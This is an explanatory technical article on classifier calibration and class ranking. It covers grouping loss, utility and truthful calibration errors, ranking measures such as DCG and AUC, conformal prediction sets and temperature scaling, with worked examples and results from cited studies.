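Calibration loss comes from probabilities that don't match the frequencies. Grouping loss comes from giving the same forecast to examples with different true probabilities. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among examples with the same forecast. Irreducible loss remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities.

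For the constant classifier, the true probabilities of B and C are always 0.10 away from the forecast, so the grouping loss is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02, and the calibration loss is zero. Under log loss, which uses Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, the grouping loss is 0.043 out of an average score of 1.030.

| Classifier and type of calibration | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Average Brier score |
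|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant classifier, full | 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Six-order classifier, full | 0.02 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Six-order classifier, class-wise | 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The six-order classifier appears twice because the split depends on how we form the groups. Its mistakes count as calibration loss if we compare whole forecasts, and as grouping loss if we compare one class at a time. Its average Brier score is 0.62 either way, compared with 0.60 for a classifier that knows the true probabilities.

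The irreducible loss is the same for every classifier on the same data, so, as *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes, it does not affect how classifiers compare. Lowering one of the other two losses can raise the other. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives an example with decision trees, which sort examples into groups through a series of questions and use the class frequencies in each group as the forecast. A tree that puts everything in one group is perfectly calibrated only because it gives every example the same forecast. Its calibration loss is 0, its grouping loss is 0.15 and its total expected loss is 0.50. A tree that keeps splitting until each group contains only one class lowers the grouping loss to 0.12, but its calibration loss rises to 0.29 and its total to 0.75.

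### Grouping loss in trained networks

The true class probabilities for a photograph are usually unknown, so nobody can calculate grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated a minimum for it. They sorted test images into 15 bins by top probability and used half of the images to train a small decision tree, which split each bin into regions where the top class was right more often or less often. The tree used the network's internal description of each image. They measured how much accuracy varied between the regions on the other half, and corrected for chance and bin width. This method misses differences within a region, so the true grouping loss could be higher.

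The tested networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. One test set was ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of those classes. The table shows the losses before and after recalibration, which here means adjusting the top probabilities to match the observed accuracy.

| Network and test set | Accuracy | Calibration loss before | Calibration loss after | Minimum grouping loss before | Minimum grouping loss after |
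|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| ViT L-16, ImageNet-R | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ViT B-16, ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary photographs | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Recalibration removed the calibration loss and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this follows from how recalibration works, since replacing each probability with the right frequency for its group doesn't split the group. If an adjustment merges groups with different frequencies, the grouping loss goes up.

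Grouping loss was substantial on ImageNet-R and close to zero on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. Similarly, a language model trained to recognize five topics in questions from Yahoo Answers had no measurable grouping loss on those topics, but a loss of at least 0.015 on five topics it had not seen.

These estimates concern only whether the top class is right. In both the constant and the six-order classifier, the top class has a true probability of 0.5 for every example, so this method would give a grouping loss of zero. The measurements show that calibrated networks can be wrong about individual examples, but not how often they misorder the classes below the top one.

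Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found the same problem in language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and calculated its confidence from how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, the confidence was close to the share of correct answers. The match was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss was only 0.002, compared with a Brier score of 0.114, so a small average loss can hide groups for which the confidence is badly wrong.

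How much grouping loss matters to a user depends on the decision. Suppose a false alarm about class C carries a penalty of 0.2 and a missed C a penalty of 0.8, so it is worth acting when the probability of C is above 0.2. The constant classifier gives C exactly 0.2 on every photograph, so its users have no reason to prefer acting to not acting, and either choice gives an average penalty of 0.16. Someone who knew the true probabilities would act only at night and have an average penalty of 0.11.

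The difference of 0.05 is the largest that this amount of grouping loss can cause. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that when the calibrated probability equals the threshold, the difference is between the grouping loss and half its square root. For class C alone, the grouping loss is 0.01, so the difference is between 0.01 and 0.05. If the threshold were 0.5, the difference would be zero, because C probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would all be too low to act on.

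### The right order with the wrong probabilities

A classifier can also order the classes perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for every example. Squaring them and dividing by their total gives the sharpened forecast (0.658, 0.237, 0.105). The order is the same, but the forecast now gives the top class a probability of about 66% when that class is correct 50% of the time. Using fourth powers instead of squares gives (0.866, 0.112, 0.022), which keeps the order but is even more overconfident.

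The sharpened forecast, made by squaring, has an expected Brier score 0.038 higher than the true probabilities would get. For the six-order classifier, which gets the order wrong half the time, the excess is only 0.02. The sharpened forecast also has the larger excess in log loss, at 0.062 compared with 0.043 for the six-order classifier.

The same is true of ranking examples in a yes-or-no problem. The ROC curve plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags as the threshold moves. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* explains, the curve stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the probabilities, so it gives no information about calibration.

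### What full calibration does guarantee

Full calibration guarantees that the forecast's order of classes is the best one available to people who see only the forecast. Among all examples with the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the classes occur in those proportions. Someone who sees only the forecast cannot tell these examples apart, so any class they guess is right with the probability the forecast gives it.

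With the constant classifier, a user who names one class does best with A, which is right 50% of the time. A user who lists two classes does best with A and B, which include the true class 80% of the time, compared with 70% for A and C. A and C would be the better list at night, but the user doesn't know which photographs were taken at night. A user who considers some mistakes worse than others can also work out the best action from the forecast alone.

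Class-wise calibration does not guarantee the right order of classes. Users of the six-order classifier who list the top two classes include the true class 80% of the time. If they learned from experience to swap the second and third classes in the first three forecasts of the table, they would include it 85% of the time, with no information beyond the forecast.

One fully calibrated classifier can be less useful than another. A classifier that gave the true probabilities for day and night would also be fully calibrated, and its users' two-class lists would include the true class 85% of the time. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of comparison Blackwell dominance. One forecast dominates another if the second can be produced from the first without seeing the outcomes, for example by averaging the day and night forecasts.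 Users of the dominant forecast do at least as well in every decision.

### Utility calibration

Full calibration is too hard to measure with many classes, so some researchers test only what matters for particular decisions. According to Hegazy and colleagues, Zhao and others proposed one such test, decision calibration, in 2021. It requires that for any decision with up to a fixed number of options, users who choose the best option according to the forecast get the average result the forecast led them to expect. This is also impractical to measure, even with two options.

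Utility calibration, which Hegazy and colleagues propose as an alternative, tests whether users can predict their own payoffs. A payoff is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the forecast and the true class.

1. For each example, use the forecast probabilities to calculate the payoff that the user should expect.

2. Take all the examples whose expected payoff falls in some range, and multiply the gap between their average expected payoff and their average actual payoff by the share of examples in the range.

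3. Report the largest result over all possible ranges.

The test searches every range, so it does not depend on a choice of bins. In the example with top probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, where the binned error was zero, it gives an error of 0.20. For a single payoff, the test's accuracy depends on the number of examples, not the number of classes. Hegazy and colleagues also prove that if a user acts when their expected payoff is above some threshold, adjusting the expected payoffs without changing their order can reduce the user's average loss by at most twice the utility calibration error.

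A rank-based payoff depends on the true class's place in the order, for example 1 for first, 0.5 for second and 0 for the rest. A top-k payoff is 1 if the true class is among the first k and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is the sum of the k largest probabilities.

A small error for these payoffs does not show that a model ranks classes correctly, so Hegazy and colleagues go too far in saying that it validates the model's ranking capabilities. The six-order classifier always gives its top two classes a combined probability of 80%. They include the true class 70% of the time in the first three forecasts of the table and 90% in the last three, which averages to 80%. The utility calibration error is therefore zero for this payoff and every other rank-based payoff, even though half of the forecasts are out of order. The test checks only whether the true class lands in each place as often,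 on average, as the forecasts predict.

Payoffs tied to particular classes can reveal the problem. Suppose a user gains 1 if B occurs and loses 1 if C occurs. The forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) predicts an average gain of 0.1, but the user actually loses 0.1 on average. The forecast (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) predicts an average loss of 0.1, but the actual average loss is 0.3. Both forecasts overestimate the average payoff by 0.2, and together they make up a third of the examples, so the utility calibration error is 0.067.

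Hegazy and colleagues compared several ways to recalibrate existing classifiers. The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer, a type of neural network, on ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number, and vector scaling adjusts each class's scores separately. Patching, their own method, repeatedly finds the payoff and range with the largest error and corrects the forecasts there.

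| Method | Binned confidence error | Top-k utility calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Patching | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Temperature scaling did better than vector scaling on the confidence error but worse on the top-k error. On one classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered the confidence error from 0.063 to 0.049 but raised the top-k error from 0.056 to 0.066. A well-calibrated top probability is therefore not good evidence that the probabilities for a shortlist are calibrated.

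Finding the worst of all rank-based or class-based payoffs would take too long, so Hegazy and colleagues tried 1,500 random payoffs of each kind on the vision transformer. Vector scaling was the best method for the rank-based payoffs and the worst for the class-based ones. Patching had an advantage in the table because it directly targets the top-k error.

### Calibration errors that reward honest forecasts

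A forecaster can also lower their binned calibration error by hiding information. Lu and colleagues call a calibration error truthful if reporting the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected error. This applies the idea of a proper scoring rule to a whole set of forecasts.

In one example, n yes-or-no questions have true probabilities of 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. With 10,000 questions and 15 equal bins, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected binned error of about 0.012, due only to chance. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 has an expected error of about 0.003, because all the questions fall in one bin, which averages out more of the chance variation. The second forecaster looks better calibrated but gives no help in ordering the questions.

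Lu and colleagues fix this by squaring the total gap in each bin instead of taking its absolute value:

squared binned error = (1/n²) × the sum over bins of (the sum of forecast − outcome in the bin)²

The expected value of this error is the squared gap between the forecasts and the true probabilities in each bin, plus a term from chance in the outcomes. The gap is zero for an honest forecaster, and the chance term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so honesty gives the lowest expected error. This argument holds for class-wise and full calibration, but not for confidence calibration, where the forecaster can also change which class is tested.

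Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for every example. A forecaster that reports these probabilities has an expected squared confidence error of 0.250/n on n examples. Another forecaster gives each class 1/3, and the software breaks the tie in favor of the second class. That class is correct a third of the time, which matches the stated confidence. This forecaster's expected error is lower, at 0.222/n, even though it doesn't rank the classes and its predicted class is not the most likely one.

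To correct this, Lu and colleagues add the share of wrong answers, divided by n, to the error. The honest forecaster's error becomes 0.750/n and the other's 0.889/n. The added term works like the penalty in the superior scoring rules, but it shrinks toward zero as the number of examples grows, so it does not change what the error measures in the long run.

Lu and colleagues tested the calibration errors on many saved versions of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, after temperature scaling. For each calibration error, they measured whether the versions with fewer wrong answers also scored lower on it. The table gives the rank correlations for 40 training runs of one small network. A value of 1 means both measures put the versions in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite orders.

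| Calibration error | 5 bins | 20 bins | 2,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence error | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Corrected squared confidence error | 0.27 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Squared class-wise error | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With the standard calibration error, changing the number of bins reversed the conclusion about whether the more accurate versions were better calibrated. Lu and colleagues conclude that the truthful errors are stable. The table supports this for the class-wise error, but much less for the corrected confidence error, whose correlation fell to 0.27 with five bins. Lu and colleagues limit their claims to classifiers that are close to calibrated, and warn that language models may not meet this condition after further training to follow instructions.

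Part of the error's agreement with accuracy follows from its definition. Lu and colleagues prove that when a classifier has perfect class-wise calibration, its expected squared class-wise error is its average Brier score divided by both the number of classes and the number of examples, n. Ranking such classifiers by this error is therefore the same as ranking them by Brier score, which usually improves with accuracy. The six-order classifier's mistakes also raise its expected error, to 0.207/n from 0.200/n for the true probabilities. Both values approach zero as n grows, however, so the error can reveal those mistakes only when there is a better classifier to compare with.

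## Which measures capture the order of the classes?

Log loss, the Brier score and the calibration errors depend on the order of the classes only through the probabilities. Ranking measures use only the order, and the common ones use only the rank of the true class. On a single label, they can therefore separate U from V but not W from W′.

### Measures of the true class's place

Let r be the rank of the true class. For one example, the measures are:

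Accuracy = 1 if r = 1, otherwise 0

Top-k accuracy = 1 if r is at most k, otherwise 0

Reciprocal rank = 1/r

Discounted cumulative gain = 1/log₂(r + 1)

Higher is better for all four measures, and each is averaged over the examples in a dataset. Reciprocal rank and discounted cumulative gain come from research on search engines, where a good result is worth less in second place than in first, but more than it would be in tenth. Reciprocal rank gives second place half the credit of first. Discounted cumulative gain falls more slowly, giving 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 for the first four places.

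If several classes are correct, discounted cumulative gain adds up their credits, and the normalized version divides the total by the largest possible total. For a photograph tagged both "dog" and "beach", the largest possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. A classifier that ranks the two tags first and third scores 1.50, or 0.92 after normalization. With one true class, the largest possible total is 1, so normalization changes nothing.

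| Forecast | Rank of A (true) | Accuracy | Top-2 accuracy | Reciprocal rank | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V = (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| W = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W′ = (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Prati and Johari write all of these measures as a single formula in which credit depends on rank, and each measure has its own schedule of credits. Another schedule multiplies the credit by a fixed factor, such as 0.8, at each step down the list, which models a reader who goes on to the next item with that probability.

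W and W′ come apart once there are labels of every class. Take the hundred photographs for which W gives the true probabilities, so that 40 are A, 35 are B and 25 are C:

| Forecast for all hundred | Accuracy | Top-2 accuracy | Reciprocal rank | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.658 | 0.746 |
| W′ | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.642 | 0.733 |

Both forecasts have the same accuracy because they put A first every time. W, which puts the more common competitor in second place, does better on the other three measures.

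A random order of the classes has an average normalized gain of 0.71 with three classes, 0.40 with fourteen and 0.12 with a thousand. A gain of 0.7 therefore means little without the number of classes.

### Ranking examples for one class

The measures above compare the classes in one row of Prati and Johari's grid, while the area under the ROC curve (AUC) compares the examples in one column. For a given class, AUC is the share of pairs, each with one example in the class and one outside it, in which the example in the class has the higher score. A tied pair counts as half.

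Suppose U, V, W and W′ are forecasts for four photographs of class A, and a fifth photograph, of class B, gets a probability of 0.30 for A. The first four photographs each get a higher probability for A than the fifth does, so the AUC for A is 1, even though V misclassifies its photograph. The AUC for A does not depend on the probabilities that the forecasts give to B and C.

The constant classifier of the previous section gives every photograph (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its order of the classes is the best available to someone who sees only the forecast, but its AUC is 0.5 for every class, the same as for random scores, because every photograph gets the same score for a given class. A classifier that could tell day from night would have an AUC of 0.62 for B and 0.66 for C.

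For a single class, both kinds of measure are averages over the examples to which the class applies. Prati and Johari average the gain, which depends on the class's rank among the other classes, while AUC averages the share of the examples where the class doesn't apply that score lower. In Prati and Johari's worked example, label A has the highest score in every row, so its normalized gain is the maximum of 1. Its scores are 0.7 and 0.6 on the two examples where it applies and 0.8 and 0.4 on the two where it doesn't, so its AUC is 0.5.

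One test used records of 2,417 yeast genes, each labeled with one or more of 14 functions. The rank correlation between a label's frequency and its normalized gain, averaged over five classifiers, was 0.97, compared with 0.22 for AUC. Normalized gain follows frequency because common labels tend to get high scores whatever the gene, and so rank first for many genes.

Two checks support this explanation. A predictor that ignored the gene and gave each label its overall frequency had an average gain of 0.40, not far below the real classifiers' 0.44. Prati and Johari also replaced each score with its percentile within its label's column. This left every AUC unchanged, but the correlation between gain and label frequency fell from 0.97 to −0.23. A high within-example rank can therefore reflect how common a label is more than how well the classifier recognizes it. The evidence comes from one dataset,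 and the rarest label had only about a dozen test examples.

### Different measures, different winners

Prati and Johari also compared the five classifiers on 593 music clips, which people had tagged with one or more of six moods. They ranked the classifiers by macro-F1, Brier score, normalized gain and AUC, and no two measures gave the same order.

Of five classifiers, a neural network with recalibrated probabilities ranked first on macro-F1, Brier score and AUC. The same network without recalibration scored slightly higher on normalized gain, 0.7343 to 0.7339. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, ranked second on Brier score, fourth on AUC and last on normalized gain. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier, ranked last on AUC but third on normalized gain.

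Most of these positions could easily change, because the experiment used a single split into training and test data and some gaps were tiny. The random forest also gave some classes tied scores in 36 of the 178 test clips. Its normalized gain is 0.716, 0.717 or 0.721 depending on how the software breaks the ties, and at 0.721 it is no longer in last place. The disagreement between the measures is more believable than any one classifier's position.

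The normalized gain also depends on how it is averaged. For these same classifiers, it is about 0.72 averaged over moods and 0.88 to 0.90 averaged over clips. Even a classifier that got every tag right would reach only 0.81 over moods, because a clip can have several moods and only one can be ranked first. The Brier score is the same with either average.

### Why order alone is never strictly proper

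For an example with one true class, the expected credit of a forecast is the sum, over the classes, of each class's true probability times the credit for its rank. Suppose a class with true probability a stands below a class with a smaller probability b. Exchanging them changes the expected credit by

(a − b) × (credit for the higher place − credit for the lower place)

which is never negative, because credits do not rise further down the list. No order therefore beats the order of the true probabilities, and the measure is proper. For W and W′, the gap in normalized gain is 0.10 × (0.631 − 0.500) = 0.013.

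It is not strictly proper, because any forecast with the same order earns the same credit. If W gives the true probabilities, the forecast (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) also averages 0.746. Prati and Johari showed this on the music clips by raising every probability from the logistic regression to a power between 0.2 and 5. AUC and the normalized gain did not change, but the Brier score did. It was best at a power of 0.93, which keeps the probabilities close to the originals.

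Even the weaker property can fail when classes are tied. Some definitions give tied classes the best of the places they share, so a forecast of one third for each class puts all three in first place and gets full credit whatever the label, while an honest forecast of W averages 0.746. Breaking ties by a fixed order removes the advantage.

Normalization causes trouble when the number of correct labels varies. Prati and Johari construct a case with three labels. In 45% of examples only the first applies, in 54% the second and third both apply, and in 1% only the second applies. The labels' probabilities are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.54, so the correct order is second, third, first.

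| Order of the labels | Expected gain | Expected normalized gain |
|---|---|---|
| Second, third, first (honest) | 1.116 | 0.775 |
| First, second, third | 1.067 | 0.831 |

Ranking labels by their true probabilities maximizes expected discounted cumulative gain (DCG), but it may not do so after normalization, which gives every example the same maximum score however many correct labels it has. Placing two correct labels second and third still earns 69% of that maximum, whereas placing a lone correct label third earns only 50%. The expected score can therefore be higher with a label that tends to be correct alone on top, even if another label is more probable. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary classification, where each example has exactly one true class. AUC has a similar weakness. Scoring examples by their true probabilities maximizes expected AUC if the labels of different examples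 are independent, but Prati and Johari prove that it may not with four or more examples and dependent labels.

### Many human votes on one example

Asking many people to label the same example is one way to learn the order of the competitors, which a single label cannot show.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 4,645 language questions with 100 votes on each. A typical question gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They compared a forecast with the vote shares in three ways:

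Entropy error = entropy of the forecast − entropy of the vote shares

Ranking score = share of questions on which the forecast orders all the classes as the votes do

Distribution error = half the sum, over the classes, of |forecast probability − vote share|

Entropy measures how evenly a list of probabilities spreads. It is 0 for a certain forecast and largest when all the classes are equally likely. If 100 people split 40, 35 and 25 between A, B and C, the running forecasts and one new one compare as follows:

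| Forecast | Entropy error | Same order as the votes? | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.008 | B and C tie | 0.05 |
| V = (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) | −0.235 | No | 0.20 |
| W = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| W′ = (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) | 0 | No | 0.10 |
| (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | −0.143 | Yes | 0.20 |

The entropy error does not detect the swap in W′, because entropy does not depend on which class has which probability. The ranking score detects the swap but is perfect for the last forecast, which is overconfident. The distribution error detects both faults but does not distinguish between them.

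Baan and colleagues then tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for this task, before and after recalibration. They also tested an "oracle" that reports the vote shares. To compute accuracy and calibration error, they treated the majority vote as the correct answer.

| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, recalibrated | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
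| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of the entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

RoBERTa chose the majority class on 74% of the questions and ranked all three classes correctly on 62%. So it misordered the other two classes on about one in six of the questions it answered correctly, a mistake that neither accuracy nor calibration error detects.

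The oracle has the worst calibration error of the three because its top class always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, while its top probability averages 75%. Baan and colleagues conclude that nobody should measure calibration against a majority vote when people really disagree. But the problem is the majority label, not calibration itself. If the recorded label were one vote drawn at random, the oracle's top class would be correct about 75% of the time and this gap would disappear.

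Recalibration cut the calibration error by almost four fifths but the distribution error by only about a sixth. It left fewer questions with very large errors, but also fewer with almost no error. For comparison, Baan and colleagues built two imitation classifiers, each from 20 of the 100 votes on every question. The two had almost identical error distributions, and RoBERTa's errors were far larger than either's, with or without recalibration. The dataset's makers had picked questions on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed, so models probably look worse here than they would on ordinary questions.

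The distribution error, which Baan and colleagues call a proper scoring rule, is proper only when the vote shares are exact. With one vote per question, the error is 1 minus the probability given to the chosen class, so it rewards exaggeration, as the points rule for students does. With 100 votes, the incentive to exaggerate is much weaker.

It also takes many votes to establish the order of the competitors. If the true shares of B and C are 35% and 25%, B ties or trails C in about one in ten samples of 100 votes and in about half of samples of five votes. Baan and colleagues did not settle how the ranking score should treat ties.

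### Labels that are themselves rankings

Another source of order is label ranking, in which people give a whole ranking instead of a single choice. Thies and colleagues define several kinds of calibration for forecasts of such rankings. With rock, pop and classical music as the items, they are:

- Full-rank calibration: among people who get the same forecast over all six orders, each order occurs as often as the forecast states.
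- Rankwise calibration: the same test for one order at a time, pooling everyone for whom that order has the same probability. It corresponds to class-wise calibration.
- Sub-k calibration: the test applies to the order of every subset of k items. With k = 2, it covers pairs such as rock against pop.
- Top-k calibration: the test applies to the first k places.

Full-rank calibration implies all the others, but none of them implies it. Neither sub-k nor top-k calibration implies the other, as two adapted counterexamples show. In both, all six orders of the classes are equally common.

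| Order | True share | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, pop, classical | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rock, classical, pop | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Pop, rock, classical | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Pop, classical, rock | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Classical, rock, pop | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Classical, pop, rock | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first forecast is right that each genre beats each other genre half the time, but it puts pop first only 1/6 of the time, when the true share is 1/3. The second forecast correctly puts each genre first 1/3 of the time, but it has rock beating pop 2/3 of the time instead of half. An ordinary class label records only first place, so no number of such labels would reveal the second forecast's error.

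Thies and colleagues tested common ranking models on two real datasets, one about films and one about politics. A model that learned each pair separately was the best calibrated on pairs, but much of that calibration was lost when they combined its pairwise probabilities into a forecast over whole rankings. The two standard models for whole rankings were mostly poorly calibrated. Testing gets harder as the number of items grows, since ten items can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. They left the rarest rankings out of their tests.

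They also examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to reflect human preferences. On a benchmark with four candidate answers per question, they converted the scores into probabilities that each answer is the best. Better-calibrated models usually chose the best answer more often, but this relationship was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

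According to Thies and colleagues, Halpern and others trained groups of reward models in 2025 so that the share of models preferring each of two answers matches the share of human judges who preferred it.

### Prediction sets need both order and size

Some uses of a forecast depend on both the order of the classes and their probabilities. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a simple way to return a set of classes instead of a single answer. The method adds classes in order, starting with the most probable, and stops when their total probability passes a threshold.

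| Forecast | Running totals | Set for a threshold of 0.50 | Set for a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.40, 0.70, 1.00 | A and B (B ties with C) | A, B and C |
| V | 0.55, 0.95, 1.00 | B | A and B |
| W | 0.40, 0.75, 1.00 | A and B | A, B and C |
| W′ | 0.40, 0.75, 1.00 | A and C | A, B and C |

At 0.50, V's set leaves out A, the true class. At 0.80, V's set includes A and is smaller than U's.

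Either kind of error can make the sets contain the true class less often than intended. With a threshold of 0.70, the set from W′ is A and C. If the true probabilities are W, that set contains the true class 65% of the time, less than the intended 70%. Suppose instead that the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and an overconfident forecast is (0.866, 0.112, 0.022). The order is right, but with a threshold of 0.80 the set contains only the first class, which is the true class 50% of the time.

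Conformal prediction repairs the threshold with labeled data. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, sets out the procedure, which runs as follows for sets that should contain the true class 90% of the time:

1. Take labeled examples that played no part in training, and calculate for each a score that measures how badly the forecast fits the label.

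2. Sort the scores. With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest.

3. For a new example, calculate the score that each class would have if it were the true one, and include every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, the sets contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the probabilities are. This average is over all the labeled samples someone might have drawn. For a particular sample of 99, the actual rate is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%.

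The score affects the size of the sets, and the main choices parallel the scoring rules. One score is 1 minus the probability of the true class. Like log loss, it is local, and it is 0.60 for all four running forecasts when the label is A. The adaptive prediction sets score adds the probabilities from the most likely class down to and including the true class, which gives 0.40 for U and 0.95 for V. The original version counts only a random part of the true class's own probability. A third score is the rank of the true class, which is 1 for U and 2 for V.

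Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, compared scores based on running totals of probability with scores based on ranks alone, using ImageNet's thousand classes and a 90% coverage target. For one network, Inception, the prediction sets averaged 88.18 classes with running totals and 6.33 with ranks alone. Running totals gave larger sets because the hundreds of tiny probabilities at the bottom of each forecast add up slowly, so many implausible classes fit under the threshold. Huang and colleagues had already recalibrated the networks, so recalibration did not fix the problem.

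A drawback of using ranks alone, which Huang and colleagues prove, is that every photograph gets a set of nearly the same size, however easy it is to classify. If the top six classes contain the true class less than 90% of the time and the top seven at least 90%, every set has six or seven classes. How often the sets contain the true class can then vary widely between photographs. If forecasts U and V are both exact for their photographs, sets of two classes contain the true class 70% of the time for photographs like U's and 95% for those like V's.

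Huang and colleagues therefore keep the top probability and replace the others with a fixed penalty for each rank below the first. They compared this method with one that uses running totals of the probabilities and one that also adds a penalty beyond a certain rank. The table shows average set sizes across twelve classifiers for a 90% coverage target.

| Dataset | Running totals | Running totals with rank penalty | Top probability and rank |
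|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 20.95 | 3.29 | 2.98 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 7.88 | 2.99 | 2.67 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1.97 | 1.79 | 1.63 |

The advantage over plain running totals is smaller when there are fewer classes, as expected if the long tail of small probabilities causes the problem. Most of the gain on ImageNet comes from the rank penalty, which keeps all the probabilities. The results show that small probabilities are unreliable in networks with many classes, but they don't show that probabilities in general are useless for building sets.

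*Trustworthy Classification through Rank-Based Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses ranks first and probabilities second, for poorly calibrated models, and reports prediction sets that are often much smaller than those of earlier methods. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that running totals also give much larger sets than the local score, although the local score can return an empty set when no class is probable enough. For classes with a natural order, *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) builds the sets from the ranked probability score instead.

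Comparisons of set size also depend on the coverage target. On ImageNet, raising the target from 90% to 95% increases the average set size for the score based on top probability and rank from 2.98 to 7.55 classes. Boman proposes averaging set size over error rates from almost zero up to the classifier's own error rate, so that the result does not depend on a single target.

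## Does recalibrating a classifier change its ranking?

Recalibration adjusts a trained classifier's probabilities using labeled examples held out from training, without retraining the classifier. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, never changes the order of the classes within a forecast, but it can change which of two examples has the higher top probability. More flexible methods can also reorder the classes, which can improve or worsen the ranking.

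### Temperature scaling

Before a neural network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Temperature scaling works on these scores:

1. Choose a positive number T, the temperature, usually the one with the lowest average log loss on the held-out examples.

2. Divide every logit by T.

3. Raise e to the power of each result, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one.

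A temperature T above 1 flattens a forecast, and a temperature below 1 sharpens it. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) notes that the same result can be computed from the probabilities alone, by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. For W = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), T = 2 means taking square roots, which gives (0.37, 0.34, 0.29), and T = 0.5 means squaring, which gives (0.46, 0.36, 0.18).

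Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the classes, because the larger of two positive numbers is still larger after both are raised to the same positive power and divided by the same total. Accuracy, top-k accuracy and reciprocal rank therefore stay the same. A temperature of 2 turns the overconfident forecast (0.658, 0.237, 0.105) back into the true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but no temperature can correct a wrong order.

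### How temperature scaling reorders examples

Suppose a classifier gives one photograph the forecast (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0) and another (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), with the most probable class first. Temperature scaling at 0.5 changes the top probabilities to 0.69 and 0.82, so the second photograph now has the higher top probability.

The reason is the spread of the remaining probability. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the top probability after scaling in a form equivalent to this:

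new top probability = 1 / (1 + the sum over the other classes of (class probability ÷ top probability)^(1/T))

In the first forecast, the only ratio above zero is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, and squaring it gives 0.44. In the second, three ratios of 0.27 add up to 0.82, and their squares add up to 0.22. Sharpening shrinks several small ratios much more than one large ratio. With two classes there is only one ratio, so temperature scaling cannot change how examples rank by top probability.

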